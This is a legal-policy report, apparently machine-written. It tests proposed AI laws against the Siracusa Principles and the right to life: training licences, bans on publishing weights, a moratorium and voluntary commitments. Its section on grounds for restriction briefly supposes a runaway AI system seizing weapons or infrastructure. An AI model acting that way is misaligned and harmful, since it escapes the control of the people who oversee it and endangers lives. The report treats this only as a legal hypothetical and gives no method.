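# The Siracusa Principles and the duty to protect life as tests of state action on catastrophic AI risk

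## The two standards and the question put to them

The Siracusa Principles and General Comment 36 both interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. A group of lawyers drew up the Principles at a conference in Sicily in 1984 to settle when a government may restrict a right. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, explains the right to life, and much of it concerns governments that fail to act when somebody else puts lives in danger. A state that forbids a company to train or publish a dangerous AI model may restrict rights without sufficient reason, but if it lets the company go ahead, it may fail the people whom the model later harms.

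### The Covenant and its committee

The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant on 16 December 1966, and it came into force in March 1976. It covers civil liberties, including life, personal liberty, privacy, movement, expression, association and fair trial, and about 175 states have joined it. Alongside it, the Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which deals with health, work and education and has its own committee. This second treaty is relevant here because some wording that people now credit to Siracusa probably started there.

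The Human Rights Committee supervises the civil and political Covenant. Its members are independent experts, and it is not a court. Governments report to it at intervals, and it discusses the reports with them and then makes recommendations. *25 Questions & Answers on Health and Human Rights* (2002), from the World Health Organization (WHO), calls this discussion a "constructive dialogue". The Committee also considers complaints from individuals whose state has agreed to that procedure. It sometimes publishes a general comment, which is an official statement of what a treaty obligation means, according to the entry on *CCPR General Comment 31* in the Bayefsky database of UN treaty documents.

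In article 2 of the Covenant, states promise to "respect and ensure" the rights it contains. The UN Human Rights Committee read this in General Comment 31, from 2004, as an obligation "both negative and positive in nature". Under the negative obligation, a government respects the right to life when its own police and soldiers do not kill unlawfully. The positive obligation requires laws, inspectors and courts, partly to protect people from one another. This distinction matters a great deal for AI companies because a private company is not a party to the Covenant and cannot break it. Under paragraph 8 of the comment, however, a state has fully met its own obligation only if it also protects individuals from private persons and entities that would impair their rights.

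A state's duty to prevent private parties from violating a right is usually called the duty to "protect". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2000) listed it as one of three obligations, alongside the duties to respect and fulfil the right. WHO's 2002 booklet gives the example of tobacco, an industry that governments have to regulate because its products injure the public. An AI developer is in the same legal position as a cigarette maker, though how far the state must go depends on how real the danger is.

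### From Siracusa to the UN

According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984), the Commission's American association had long observed governments using unwarranted states of emergency to repress their people, very often on the pretext of a threat to the nation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows emergency measures and ordinary restrictions on several rights, but its clauses on both are short and leave much to the judgment of the government that invokes them. So 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa from 30 April to 4 May 1984 to work out what the clauses permit. They came from 17 countries, including Hungary, Poland, the United States and Britain, and from the UN's human rights centre, the International Labour Organisation and the sponsoring bodies.

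The Siracusa Principles have 76 numbered paragraphs. The first 38 deal with ordinary restrictions and the rest with emergencies. In August 1984 the Dutch government sent the text to the UN and asked for it to be circulated to members of the Commission on Human Rights, then the UN's main political body for human rights. It came out the next month as an annex to the Commission's *Status of the International Covenants on Human Rights* (1984). The Dutch wrote that members would find it "extremely useful" to know the Principles and could examine them more closely "if they so wish", but did not ask any UN body to adopt them. The first page carries the heading of the UN's Economic and Social Council, which may be why a public-health article, *Tuberculosis, human rights, and law reform*, credits the Principles to the Council.

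Legally, then, the Principles are the opinion of a private group of experts. The participants, however, considered that they "reflect the present state of international law", except for some recommendations, which they marked with "should" instead of "shall". The participants had no power to make law, so a reader has to check this claim against the treaty clause by clause. The International Commission of Jurists, one of the original sponsors, takes a modest view of the Principles' rank. Its *Human Rights Public Health Emergencies* (2024) puts them among standards "developed through expert consensus", separately from the treaties.

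A general comment ranks somewhat higher than the Siracusa Principles because the Covenant gives the Committee the power to issue it, but it is not a treaty and does not bind any state by itself. Strictly speaking, a government can violate article 6 of the Covenant, on life, or article 19, on expression, but not Siracusa or General Comment 36. Lawyers use the two documents to argue about what those articles require.

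The difference in rank matters less in practice. The article *Human Rights and Covid-19 pandemic* treats both the Principles and the Committee's comments as "authoritative guidance". It also quotes a passage of General Comment 31 in which the Committee requires states to demonstrate that a restriction is necessary, keep it proportionate to a legitimate aim and leave the essence of the right intact. The Siracusa Principles contain the same requirements, so the core of the test has the Committee's backing even if the Principles are dismissed as a conference paper. The passage offers no support for their more detailed rules, such as the narrow definition of national security.

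### The five-part summary

Many readers meet the Principles as a list of five conditions: a basis in law, a legitimate aim, strict necessity, the least intrusive means and, depending on the version, either a ban on arbitrariness or a requirement of review. The list is not in the 1984 text and probably comes from WHO, whose 2002 booklet printed five bullet points in a box headed "The Siracusa Principles". They were meant to help health officials judge when they may restrict rights, for instance by quarantining somebody with Ebola. The fifth point was that the restriction should not be drafted or imposed arbitrarily, meaning in an unreasonable or discriminatory way. The review requirement was in a separate sentence, which said that public-health restrictions should be "of limited duration and subject to review". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had used the same words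 two years earlier in its comment on the right to health, which the booklet cites shortly afterwards. The requirement therefore seems to have reached the summary through the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the twin of the treaty that the Principles interpret.

The wording changed again in January 2007, when WHO, faced with a form of tuberculosis that resisted most drugs, reused the list in its *Guidance on human rights and involuntary detention*. This version also required a restriction to be based on scientific evidence and open to appeal as well as review. WHO's 2010 tuberculosis guidance, excerpted in HHR Guide's *TB and Freedom of Movement*, introduced its conditions for detaining patients with the phrase "As set forth in the Siracusa Principles". The law-reform article on tuberculosis reports that the Principles themselves require such measures to be "evidence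 based". The closest wording in the original is in paragraph 10, which requires any assessment of necessity to rest on "objective considerations".

WHO's summary of the Principles is adequate for a health ministry dealing with one infectious patient, but some of its differences from the Principles would change the result for AI laws. WHO's second condition requires a "legitimate objective of general interest", which would cover almost anything a government cares about. The Principles require the aim to be one of the grounds recognised in the relevant article of the Covenant, such as national security or public order. A state that limited a Covenant right to help its domestic AI industry would therefore meet WHO's condition but not the one in the Principles.

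The word "strictly" is also out of place. For ordinary restrictions, the Siracusa Principles use "necessary", which they explain as requiring a pressing need and a proportionate response. They reserve "strictly necessary" for emergencies, except in one rule about closing a trial to the public. The difference matters because the emergency rules also exclude measures taken merely from fear of a potential danger. Anyone who applies the emergency wording to ordinary laws may apply that exclusion too. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns potential danger, so this mistake could rule out regulation before anyone had weighed the case for it.

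WHO's list does not include proportionality as a separate item. The comment of 2000 treated it as another name for choosing the least restrictive alternative, but the 1984 text makes them separate requirements. A long halt to AI research, for example, might be the least restrictive measure that would work and still do more harm than the protection justifies.

The part of the Principles on ordinary restrictions gives people a right to challenge an abusive restriction and obtain a remedy, but it sets no time limit on restrictions. The Principles require regular review by the legislature only in emergencies. A permanent licensing law therefore does not fail the 1984 test merely because it has no expiry date, although the lack of one would count against it under later public-health guidance.

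### Limitation, derogation and arbitrary deprivation of life

Necessity and proportionality appear in three separate legal tests, which writers often conflate. An epidemic shows how the tests differ. If a government confines an infected traveller under its public-health law, that is a limitation, an ordinary restriction of a right (here freedom of movement) on a ground that the Covenant names. A government may impose a limitation without an emergency if it meets the conditions. Limitation clauses differ from right to right. The one on expression, which *Four Key Questions to Guide Human Rights–based Social Listening during Infodemics* quotes in full, allows restrictions that are necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

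Now suppose the epidemic spreads out of control. The government proclaims a state of emergency, suspends its duty to allow public assemblies and notifies the other parties to the Covenant through the UN Secretary-General. This is a derogation, a temporary suspension of some treaty duties, and it requires an actual or imminent danger that threatens the life of the nation. Under paragraph 53 of the Principles, a government may not derogate where ordinary limitations would be enough to deal with the threat. Certain rights stay in force throughout, including the right to life, freedom from torture and freedom of thought.

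Finally, a guard shoots a man who is walking out of quarantine. Article 6 does not list public interests for which a state may restrict the right to life, and a state may not suspend that right even in an emergency. The test is whether the killing was arbitrary. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a killing that complies with domestic law can still be arbitrary if it was unjust, unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary, disproportionate or carried out without due process. Police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat, so a guard who fires only to stop an escape has broken the rule.

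The infodemics article just mentioned calls the right to life absolute, but the Committee states that it is not. They disagree partly about what the word means. People tend to call a right "absolute" when no emergency permits a state to set it aside, and this is true of the right to life, yet a killing in self-defence can be lawful. The Siracusa Principles do not address when a killing is arbitrary. According to their introduction, arbitrariness was a separate criterion bearing on the scope of rights, and the participants had no time to examine it. Anyone who uses the Siracusa conditions to decide whether a death was arbitrary is therefore applying them to a question that the experts expressly left unexamined.

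A government that merely permits private AI development does not fit easily under any of the three, because it restricts nobody, suspends nothing, and its own agents kill no one. But it does have a duty to protect life. The Committee expects due diligence under that duty, meaning reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from companies. If people died, a lawyer could also argue that the state's inaction was itself an arbitrary deprivation of life, since the Committee defines deprivation to include foreseeable and preventable deaths caused by omission. That argument is harder to make against a state that tried to prevent the deaths and failed.

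### Four choices for a government

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes deaths on a mass scale, up to human extinction. Misuse might mean a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen. Loss of control would mean a system acting in ways that its operators did not intend and could not stop. The participants at Siracusa were concerned with generals and emergency decrees, so applying their text to AI means reasoning from broad wording. This report applies that reasoning to four specific decisions a government might take about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

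One is a licence for large training runs. In training, a developer fits a model to data, and the amount of computation used, usually called compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Under this law, nobody may start a run above a fixed amount of compute until a public authority has approved it.

Another government bans the publication of a model's weights, but only if an authority has found the model dangerous. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the ban, the developer may still sell access to the model from its own computers.

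The third choice is a two-year moratorium on training new frontier models. It applies to everyone in the country, however careful they are, but existing models stay in use.

Or the government may permit development and rely on voluntary commitments. Companies publish promises about testing and security, and no regulator can enforce them.

The licence, the publication ban and the moratorium all restrict what people may do, and where they limit a Covenant right, the government has to justify the limit under the conditions in the Siracusa Principles. The duty to protect life also applies to them, because a badly drawn restriction may protect nobody. For example, a compute threshold set too high would let through the models it was meant to catch. A government that chooses permission with voluntary commitments has nothing to justify under the Principles and has to defend its choice entirely under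 the duty to protect life. A government might find that the moratorium goes further than the Principles allow and that voluntary commitments fall short of what the duty requires, which would leave it to choose among the measures in between. It might also find that experts disagree so widely about the danger that neither test rules out very much.

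## Which rights a restriction on AI development would limit

The Covenant contains no general freedom to do as one likes, and no right to property or trade. A law can therefore cost an AI developer billions without limiting any Covenant right, in which case the Siracusa Principles do not apply. Anyone who invokes them against a licensing requirement, a publication ban or a moratorium has to name the right it limits and who holds that right. The plausible candidates are freedom of expression, privacy, scientific research and, in Europe, property and business.

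### Companies and the people who work for them

Any of these laws would most obviously hurt companies, which hold no rights under the Covenant. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004), "the beneficiaries of the rights recognized by the Covenant are individuals", and only individuals can send the Committee a complaint. But they may claim that a measure against a company violates their own rights. For instance, if a government closes a newspaper, the editor can complain that she can no longer publish.

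An AI researcher could make the same argument about a ban on publishing weights, but its strength would depend on her employer. Some developers routinely publish weights, and a ban would stop their staff from doing so. But many of the leading companies already forbid employees to release weights, so a researcher at one of them could hardly complain that the state had silenced her. Investors have an even weaker case, since they would lose only money.

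People who wanted to download the model may have a better claim than those who built it. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it, so a university group that studies other people's models could object to the ban. The group would probably have to be in the country that imposed the ban, because although Article 19 applies "regardless of frontiers", a state owes Covenant rights only to people in its territory or subject to its jurisdiction.

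### Papers, code and weights

A ban on publishing AI research papers would clearly limit freedom of expression. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), that freedom covers every form of idea and opinion that can be communicated to others, including teaching and possibly advertising. The Committee also considers it generally inappropriate for official-secrets laws and similar laws to cover information about scientific progress. A government that used such a law to suppress a paper on training methods would therefore have a weak initial case.

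Source code also fits fairly easily within article 19, which the Committee reads as covering electronic and internet-based forms of expression. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, and a training script may describe a method more exactly than the paper that goes with it.

It is harder to decide whether article 19 protects publishing a model's weights, and the Committee's comment mentions neither weights nor software. A large model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Most people who download them want to run the model, not learn what its developer thinks, so publishing weights looks more like handing out a machine than publishing a book. But article 19 protects "information and ideas of all kinds", and researchers learn things from weights that they cannot learn by using a model through a company's website. For example, they can examine how the model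 stores facts or test how easily somebody could remove its safety training.

The argument that article 19 covers model weights seems slightly better than the argument that it doesn't. A digital photograph is also a string of numbers that means nothing until a machine processes it, and photographs count as expression. The comparison is imperfect, because opening a photograph produces a picture, while a running model may write software or operate a computer. Still, a cautious government would assume that article 19 applies and prepare its justification, since the only consequence of being wrong would be some unnecessary paperwork.

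If article 19 does apply, the scope of the ban matters. The UN Human Rights Committee says that restrictions on internet publishing should generally target specific content, and it rejects generic bans on sites and systems. Banning models that an authority has individually found dangerous is consistent with this, but shutting down a website that hosts thousands of models because three of them are dangerous is not.

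For newspapers and other print media, the Committee allows a ban on a whole publication only if it contains specific content that the state may prohibit and that cannot be separated from the rest. A developer could argue by analogy that it should be free to remove a model's knowledge of pathogens and publish what remains. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on engineering, because the developer has not really separated the knowledge if buyers or downloaders can restore it with a little further training.

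### Whether training a model is expression

A licensing requirement for large training runs restricts making a model, which comes before publishing it. Those who regard training as expression point out that the developer chooses the texts, decides how the model should answer and creates something that may talk to millions of people. Similarly, a government could not defend a ban on printing presses by saying that operating a press is not speech. The Committee's comment gives this argument some support, because it protects the means of disseminating expression and applies article 19 to restrictions on search engines, which do much the same job as a model that answers questions.

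This is a good argument against stopping people from using models, but a weaker one against stopping training. During training, computers adjust numbers for weeks or months without communicating anything to anyone, and the developer may never release the result. If producing something informative counted as expression, then breeding a virus in a laboratory to learn how it spreads would count too, and biosafety rules would limit free speech. The printing-press comparison also leaves out that, under the two-year moratorium, people can still use existing models and remain free to write and publish.

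Whether a restriction limits freedom of expression could depend on the government's purpose. A compute threshold that applies to everybody does not single out any message, but a government that refused training licences to developers whose earlier models had criticised the president would be using the licence to control expression. The Human Rights Committee does not allow a state to prohibit an information system from publishing material solely because the material may criticise the government.

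A training run is probably not itself expression, and a compute-based licence probably limits expression only indirectly. This interpretation relies on analogy, since the Committee wrote its comment years before chatbots based on large language models came into general use.

### Privacy

An authority cannot enforce a compute licence unless it knows who is running large computations. It would probably require cloud companies, which rent out computers, to identify their biggest customers and report how much computing power those customers use. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy or correspondence. A report that a company used ten thousand chips for a month contains little information about any individual, and the company has no Covenant right to privacy. But researchers have a claim under Article 17 if inspectors may read their files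 and messages.

A register of customers could raise a smaller problem if it named people. The Committee holds that individuals should be able to find out whether automatic files contain personal data about them, what the data are for and who controls the files. A monitoring law would need to give the people named in the register a way to find this out.

Unlike article 19, article 17 does not list grounds for restrictions, so a government has more freedom in choosing its aim. The test is whether the interference is arbitrary. The experts at Siracusa had no time to examine that concept, so their Principles give limited help. The government must still show that the measure is necessary and proportionate, as the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 31 requires of restrictions in general.

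### Scientific research

The right that best fits a training run is in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Training a frontier model is partly an experiment, because developers cannot fully predict what the model will be able to do. A moratorium prohibits this experiment, and a licensing requirement allows it only with permission.

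Researchers hold this freedom. The same article also gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a patient waiting for a drug that a future model might help discover has an interest too, though a rather speculative one. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) gives official guidance on the article. It opens by acknowledging that rapid scientific development has benefited human rights but has also brought risks, and that people share both unequally.

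A state can limit this right on much broader grounds than it can limit freedom of expression. Article 4 of the treaty allows limits that are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right and serve solely to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". Preventing mass death promotes the general welfare. The dispute would therefore be over whether the measure leaves researchers enough freedom, and a two-year halt on the largest models would leave most AI research unaffected.

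The Siracusa Principles do not interpret the economic and social Covenant, which protects research, so a researcher who wants to use them against a moratorium has to present her complaint as one about expression, where her case is weaker. The treaty rights she can claim also depend on her country. Of the two Covenants, the United States has ratified only the civil and political one, so an American researcher has a treaty right to expression but not to research. China has ratified only the economic and social one, which gives a Chinese researcher a right to research but not to expression.

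### Property and business in Europe

Companies hold rights in Europe. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles "every natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. A developer barred from publishing its weights could argue that it has lost control of an asset, and one barred from training models could argue that its data centre has been left idle.

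These claims are easier to bring than to win, because European states may control the use of property in the general interest and the Charter allows limits that meet objectives of general interest recognised by the EU. Almost any serious safety law would have an acceptable aim, so the company would have to argue that the measure was excessive.

Companies can also rely on freedom of expression under article 10 of the European Convention. Unlike the Covenant's article on expression, article 10 lists public safety as a ground for restrictions. A European government has to comply with both treaties, so it cannot use the longer European list to excuse a breach of the Covenant. Conversely, under the Siracusa Principles, a state may not use the Covenant's limitation clauses to reduce rights that another international obligation protects more fully.

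| Right | Who holds it | Grounds on which a state may limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Expression (Covenant, article 19) | Individuals | Rights or reputations of others; national security; public order; public health or morals |
| Privacy (Covenant, article 17) | Individuals | No list; the interference must be lawful and not arbitrary |
| Scientific research (economic and social covenant, article 15) | Researchers | General welfare in a democratic society |
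| Expression (European Convention, article 10) | Individuals and companies | National security, territorial integrity or public safety; prevention of disorder or crime; health or morals; reputation or rights of others; confidential information; authority of the courts |
| Property (European Convention, first protocol) | Individuals and companies | Public or general interest, and securing payment of taxes or penalties |
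| Business (EU Charter, article 16) | Individuals and companies | Objectives of general interest recognised by the EU; rights and freedoms of others |

### Which ground fits which danger

The natural reason for restricting a dangerous model is public safety. The Siracusa Principles define this as protection against danger to people's lives or physical integrity, or serious damage to their property. That would cover every kind of catastrophic AI risk. The Covenant names public safety as a ground for limiting assembly, association and the practice of religion, but article 19, which protects expression, does not include it. The UN Human Rights Committee forbids restrictions on expression for any reason outside the article's own list, even one that would justify limiting another Covenant right. A government that bans the publication of model weights therefore has to justify the ban on a ground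 that article 19 lists.

National security is a narrow ground for limiting rights under the Principles. Paragraph 29 allows a state to invoke it only to protect the nation's existence, territorial integrity or political independence "against force or threat of force". Paragraph 30 excludes merely local or relatively isolated threats to law and order. The experts wanted to stop governments from calling every strike or protest a security matter, but their definition also excludes some dangers that are not pretexts for repression.

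Biological weapons fit the definition fairly easily. A hostile state or terrorist group that released an engineered pathogen would be using force, and a bad enough pandemic could threaten the nation's existence. The public health ground is even easier to meet. The Principles require a serious threat to the health of the population or individual members of it, and measures "specifically aimed at preventing disease or injury". A ban triggered when tests show that a model gives real help with making pathogens meets that description. A compute threshold is harder to defend on this ground because it covers every large model, including those that contain little knowledge of biology.

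A cyberattack that makes a chemical plant explode probably counts as force, but the theft of a bank's records does not. Public order is the more natural ground, since the Principles define it as "the sum of rules which ensure the functioning of society", and the failure of a power grid or payment system would disrupt that functioning. But this definition could justify almost anything. To contain it, the Principles make respect for human rights part of public order and require parliaments, courts or other independent bodies to control the agencies that enforce it. The Committee's own examples, rules on speeches in a particular public place and contempt of court, are modest, and a national AI law based on public order would go well beyond them.

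Loss of control fits the national security ground worst, because there may be no attacker. Paragraph 29 does not specify who must use the force, so a lawyer could argue that an AI system that seized weapons or infrastructure would meet the definition, just as an invading army would. Before that happens, however, there is only a possibility that a system will use force, and "threat of force" normally means that somebody is threatening to use it. The Principles also require limitation clauses to be interpreted strictly and in favour of the rights at issue. Public health is a similarly difficult fit. Deaths caused by a runaway system are injuries in a sense, but if public health covered every kind of injury, the Covenant would have had no reason to list public safety alongside it in other articles.

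For all three dangers, the rights of others are a better ground for restriction. The Committee reads these as including the rights in the Covenant and in human rights law more generally, and the Siracusa Principles go further by including some rights that the Covenant does not recognise. The right to life is in the Covenant, so it qualifies under either reading. The "others" may be individuals or members of a community, so a state could justify restricting a model's publication as protecting the lives of people the model might kill.

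To some extent, this brings public safety back in as a ground, since nearly every safety rule protects somebody's life. But the UN Human Rights Committee also requires the state to show the precise nature of the threat and "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". If tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the connection between publishing the model and the danger is fairly direct. In a loss-of-control case, somebody has to download the model, develop it further and lose control of it, and the system then has to do serious harm that nobody stops. Experts disagree about several of those steps. Even after the state has found a ground, its main difficulty with loss of control is therefore likely to be proving the connection.

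A government should also state in the law all its reasons for a restriction. Under both the Principles and the Committee's comment, a state may apply a restriction only for the purpose for which it was prescribed. If a statute mentions only biological weapons, the authority cannot later use that statute to block a model for fear of losing control of the model.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to establish by statute that computing is a protected right. Montana's governor signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to own and use computational resources from the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. It requires state and local restrictions on lawful private computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly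 tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples are requiring risk-management policies for critical infrastructure controlled by AI, and preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. The list is open, so preventing a catastrophe would presumably qualify. This makes Montana's test looser than article 19, which has a closed list of grounds, but it is stricter in that it applies more widely. "Computational resources" include hardware, algorithms and machine learning, and "government actions" include permits, so a Montana licence for training runs would have to pass the test whether or not training counts as expression.

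The Act does not make clear whether its test covers every restriction on computing. The operative section refers to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read those words as describing all restrictions on computing, or it could require a challenger to prove an infringement first. The findings at the start of the Act favour the wider reading, because there the test applies to "any restrictions".

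Advocates have sometimes misdescribed the final law. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that supports such laws, quotes a version that limited the compelling interest to public health or safety. Those words appear in an earlier draft from the Montana Legislature, but not in the Act. The Mackinac Center also says the law requires a shutdown mechanism that returns control to humans. The legislature removed that requirement and kept only a duty to develop a risk-management policy after deploying an AI system that controls critical infrastructure.

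Similar proposals in other states have had mixed results. Montana's law is worded almost identically to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for states to copy, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Gizmodo also reported that an Idaho bill had failed in committee and that critics expected such laws to benefit mainly large corporations. In early 2026, legislatures in Ohio and South Carolina were considering bills. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject by voice vote in January, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). An ordinary bill there was sent to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The trade association NetChoice had supported that bill because it would impose "strict scrutiny",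 the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights, as its *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) explains.

Montana's Act would not obstruct a national licensing system, because it binds only state and local government and does not override federal law. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature could pass an AI licensing law and exempt it from the Act's test, though state agencies, counties and cities could not make such an exemption.

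## Legal basis, necessity and least restrictive means

Under the Siracusa Principles, an AI law that limits rights needs more than a permitted ground. It must also be clear, answer a pressing need, restrict people no more than its purpose requires, and be proportionate to the protection it gives. Paragraph 12 requires the state to justify the limitation. A ban on publishing model weights probably limits a Covenant right. It is doubtful whether a training licence or a moratorium does, but we assume here that both do.

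### A law that developers can follow

Paragraph 5 of the Siracusa Principles requires every limitation on a right to be "provided for by law" and compatible with the objects and purposes of the Covenant. Paragraphs 15 to 18, in the text that the UN Commission on Human Rights circulated, set the requirements for that law. It must be a national law "of general application" that is consistent with the Covenant and in force when the state applies the limitation. It must not be arbitrary or unreasonable, it must be "clear and accessible to everyone", and it must provide safeguards and remedies against abuse.

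Informal pressure fails the legal basis test. If a minister calls an AI company and threatens it to make it hold back a model, the restriction has no basis in law, however dangerous the model is. A decree against one named company also fails, because it is not general. The ban on publishing weights does lead to a decision about a single model, but that is acceptable if a statute sets the same criteria for every developer.

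The licence and the moratorium both need a rule for which training runs they cover, and the obvious one is a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk". A US framework for AI exports used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. A compute threshold is clear because developers can estimate how much compute a run will use before they start it, so they know whether they need permission.

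A fixed compute threshold soon stops singling out frontier models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* put those models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported in February 2025 that no known model had crossed 10²⁶. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 81 models would have crossed it by the end of 2028, and 165 the EU's lower threshold. By then, a law meant for a few exceptional models would cover dozens of fairly ordinary ones.

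An outdated compute threshold is a serious defect in a law, but it doesn't make the law unclear. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is just as clear after cars get better brakes. The threshold is harder to justify when the test turns to necessity and least restrictive means, because it restricts developers whose models no longer need special attention. It can also miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute.

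A legislature could keep its definition of frontier AI from going out of date by defining the frontier relative to other models. The AI Act also does this, by referring to capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI in almost the same words. However, developers cannot fully predict a model's capabilities, so they might learn only after training that they had needed a licence to begin. The Human Rights Committee's comment on freedom of expression requires a law to be precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. A relative definition can meet that requirement for duties that start after training, such as testing a model before release, but it is a poor basis for punishing somebody for starting a training run.

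The licensing law would therefore work better with a threshold that the authority can change by published notice. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, both the EU's AI Office and the US export-control bureau had the power to adjust the scope of their rules. The statute should say what the authority must consider before it changes the threshold, since otherwise the authority could set it at will. And because paragraph 15 requires the law to be in force when the state applies it, an authority that lowers the threshold in March cannot fine a developer for a run that finished in February. A fixed threshold is less of a problem in the moratorium, where it lasts only two years and has less time to become outdated.

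The weights ban needs to define "dangerous". Schuett and colleagues distinguish high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", from specific rules. A principle may work as a licence condition, since developers can ask the authority what it means before they act, but as a prohibition with a penalty, it would leave them guessing what was forbidden. A clearer law would forbid publishing a model's weights if tests show that the model gives people without training in biology substantial help in making a listed pathogen. The authority could publish what the tests cover but keep the questions secret, because some would be hazardous to publish and developers might train their models to pass.

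### A pressing need

Under paragraph 10 of the Siracusa Principles, a limitation is "necessary" only if it rests on a ground that the relevant article recognises, responds to "a pressing public or social need", pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The state must assess necessity on objective considerations, so a minister's alarm or a chief executive's prediction that his company's product may cause a catastrophe is not enough.

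A need can be pressing even if the danger is not imminent, because imminence is a requirement of the rules on emergencies. In an ordinary case, the need can be pressing because the state will lose its chance to act. Since nobody can recall published weights, an authority with good evidence that a model is dangerous has to act before publication, even if the first misuse is years away. The licence is harder to justify on this basis, because a developer can still delete a trained model that turns out to be dangerous, unless the danger arises during training or internal use. For the moratorium, the government would have to explain why it must begin now and why it should last two years instead of one or five.

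When a state restricts expression, the Human Rights Committee also expects it to demonstrate the threat "in specific and individualized fashion". The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, quotes this phrase in its analysis of AI governance. The weights ban meets this requirement most easily because the authority examines one model and gives its reasons. A licensing authority can do something similar when it refuses an application, but the duty to apply falls on everyone above the threshold. The moratorium cannot meet the requirement in the same way because it forbids models that nobody has built.

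A defender of the moratorium could reply that the Committee had in mind governments that censor particular articles or websites, and that safety laws normally regulate whole classes of things. Aviation authorities ground a whole type of aircraft after two crashes without proving that each remaining plane would crash. That is a fair point, but those authorities have two crashes to examine. A government with no comparable event to examine would have to show objectively that it cannot tell safe frontier models from unsafe ones, and that this inability is dangerous.

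The Siracusa Principles give the state the burden of justification but set no standard of proof. *Epistemic constitutionalism* (2025), an article about factual evidence in legal reasoning, argues that both burdens and standards of proof should be clear when legal principles decide a case. With AI, the standard could determine the result. A government that had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not could do almost nothing about unlikely disasters, while one that needed only a plausible story could forbid nearly anything. A sensible court would require the government to prove that the risk exists, not that the disaster will happen. For example, if engineers had firmly established that a dam had a one-in-fifty chance of failing next year, no one would expect the town below to wait until the chance exceeded one in two. It is less clear whether anyone can establish the probability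 of an AI catastrophe as firmly.

### What the alternatives could achieve

Paragraph 11 forbids a state to use "more restrictive means than are required for the achievement of the purpose". Under the equivalent rule in constitutional law, as Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, an alternative counts against the government only if it interferes less with the right and serves the purpose "at least as well". So a developer's objection that audits would be gentler than a licence succeeds only if audits would also work as well.

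Whether a less restrictive measure would suffice therefore depends on how the government describes its purpose. If it wants to remove every risk from new frontier models, only a ban will achieve that. If it wants developers to take more care, requiring them to publish their safety plans might be enough. A court should be suspicious of a purpose that the government has evidently written to fit the measure. A reasonable purpose for all three AI laws would be to reduce substantially the chance that a frontier model causes mass deaths, and judging the alternatives against that purpose gives quite different results.

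Audits are the least restrictive serious option. Outside experts examine a model and the developer's precautions, then report what they find. This could reveal dangers that a company has missed or chosen not to disclose, and publicity might shame it into acting. But finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen achieves little if the company may still publish the weights. If the law lets the auditor forbid publication, the audit becomes close to a licensing requirement. An audit after training also comes too late to prevent dangers that arise during training.

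Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful without any official telling them how. It suits common harms that a company can afford to compensate, such as injuries to a few customers from a faulty product. Mass death is rare, and no company could afford to compensate for it. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if a disaster that killed ten thousand people was enough to bankrupt it, one that killed ten million would cost its shareholders no more. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available, but no insurer could cover the worst cases, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Fault is also hard to prove when a stranger has altered a published model. Liability is a useful addition to other measures, but it is less effective at preventing mass death than a rule that stops the dangerous act.

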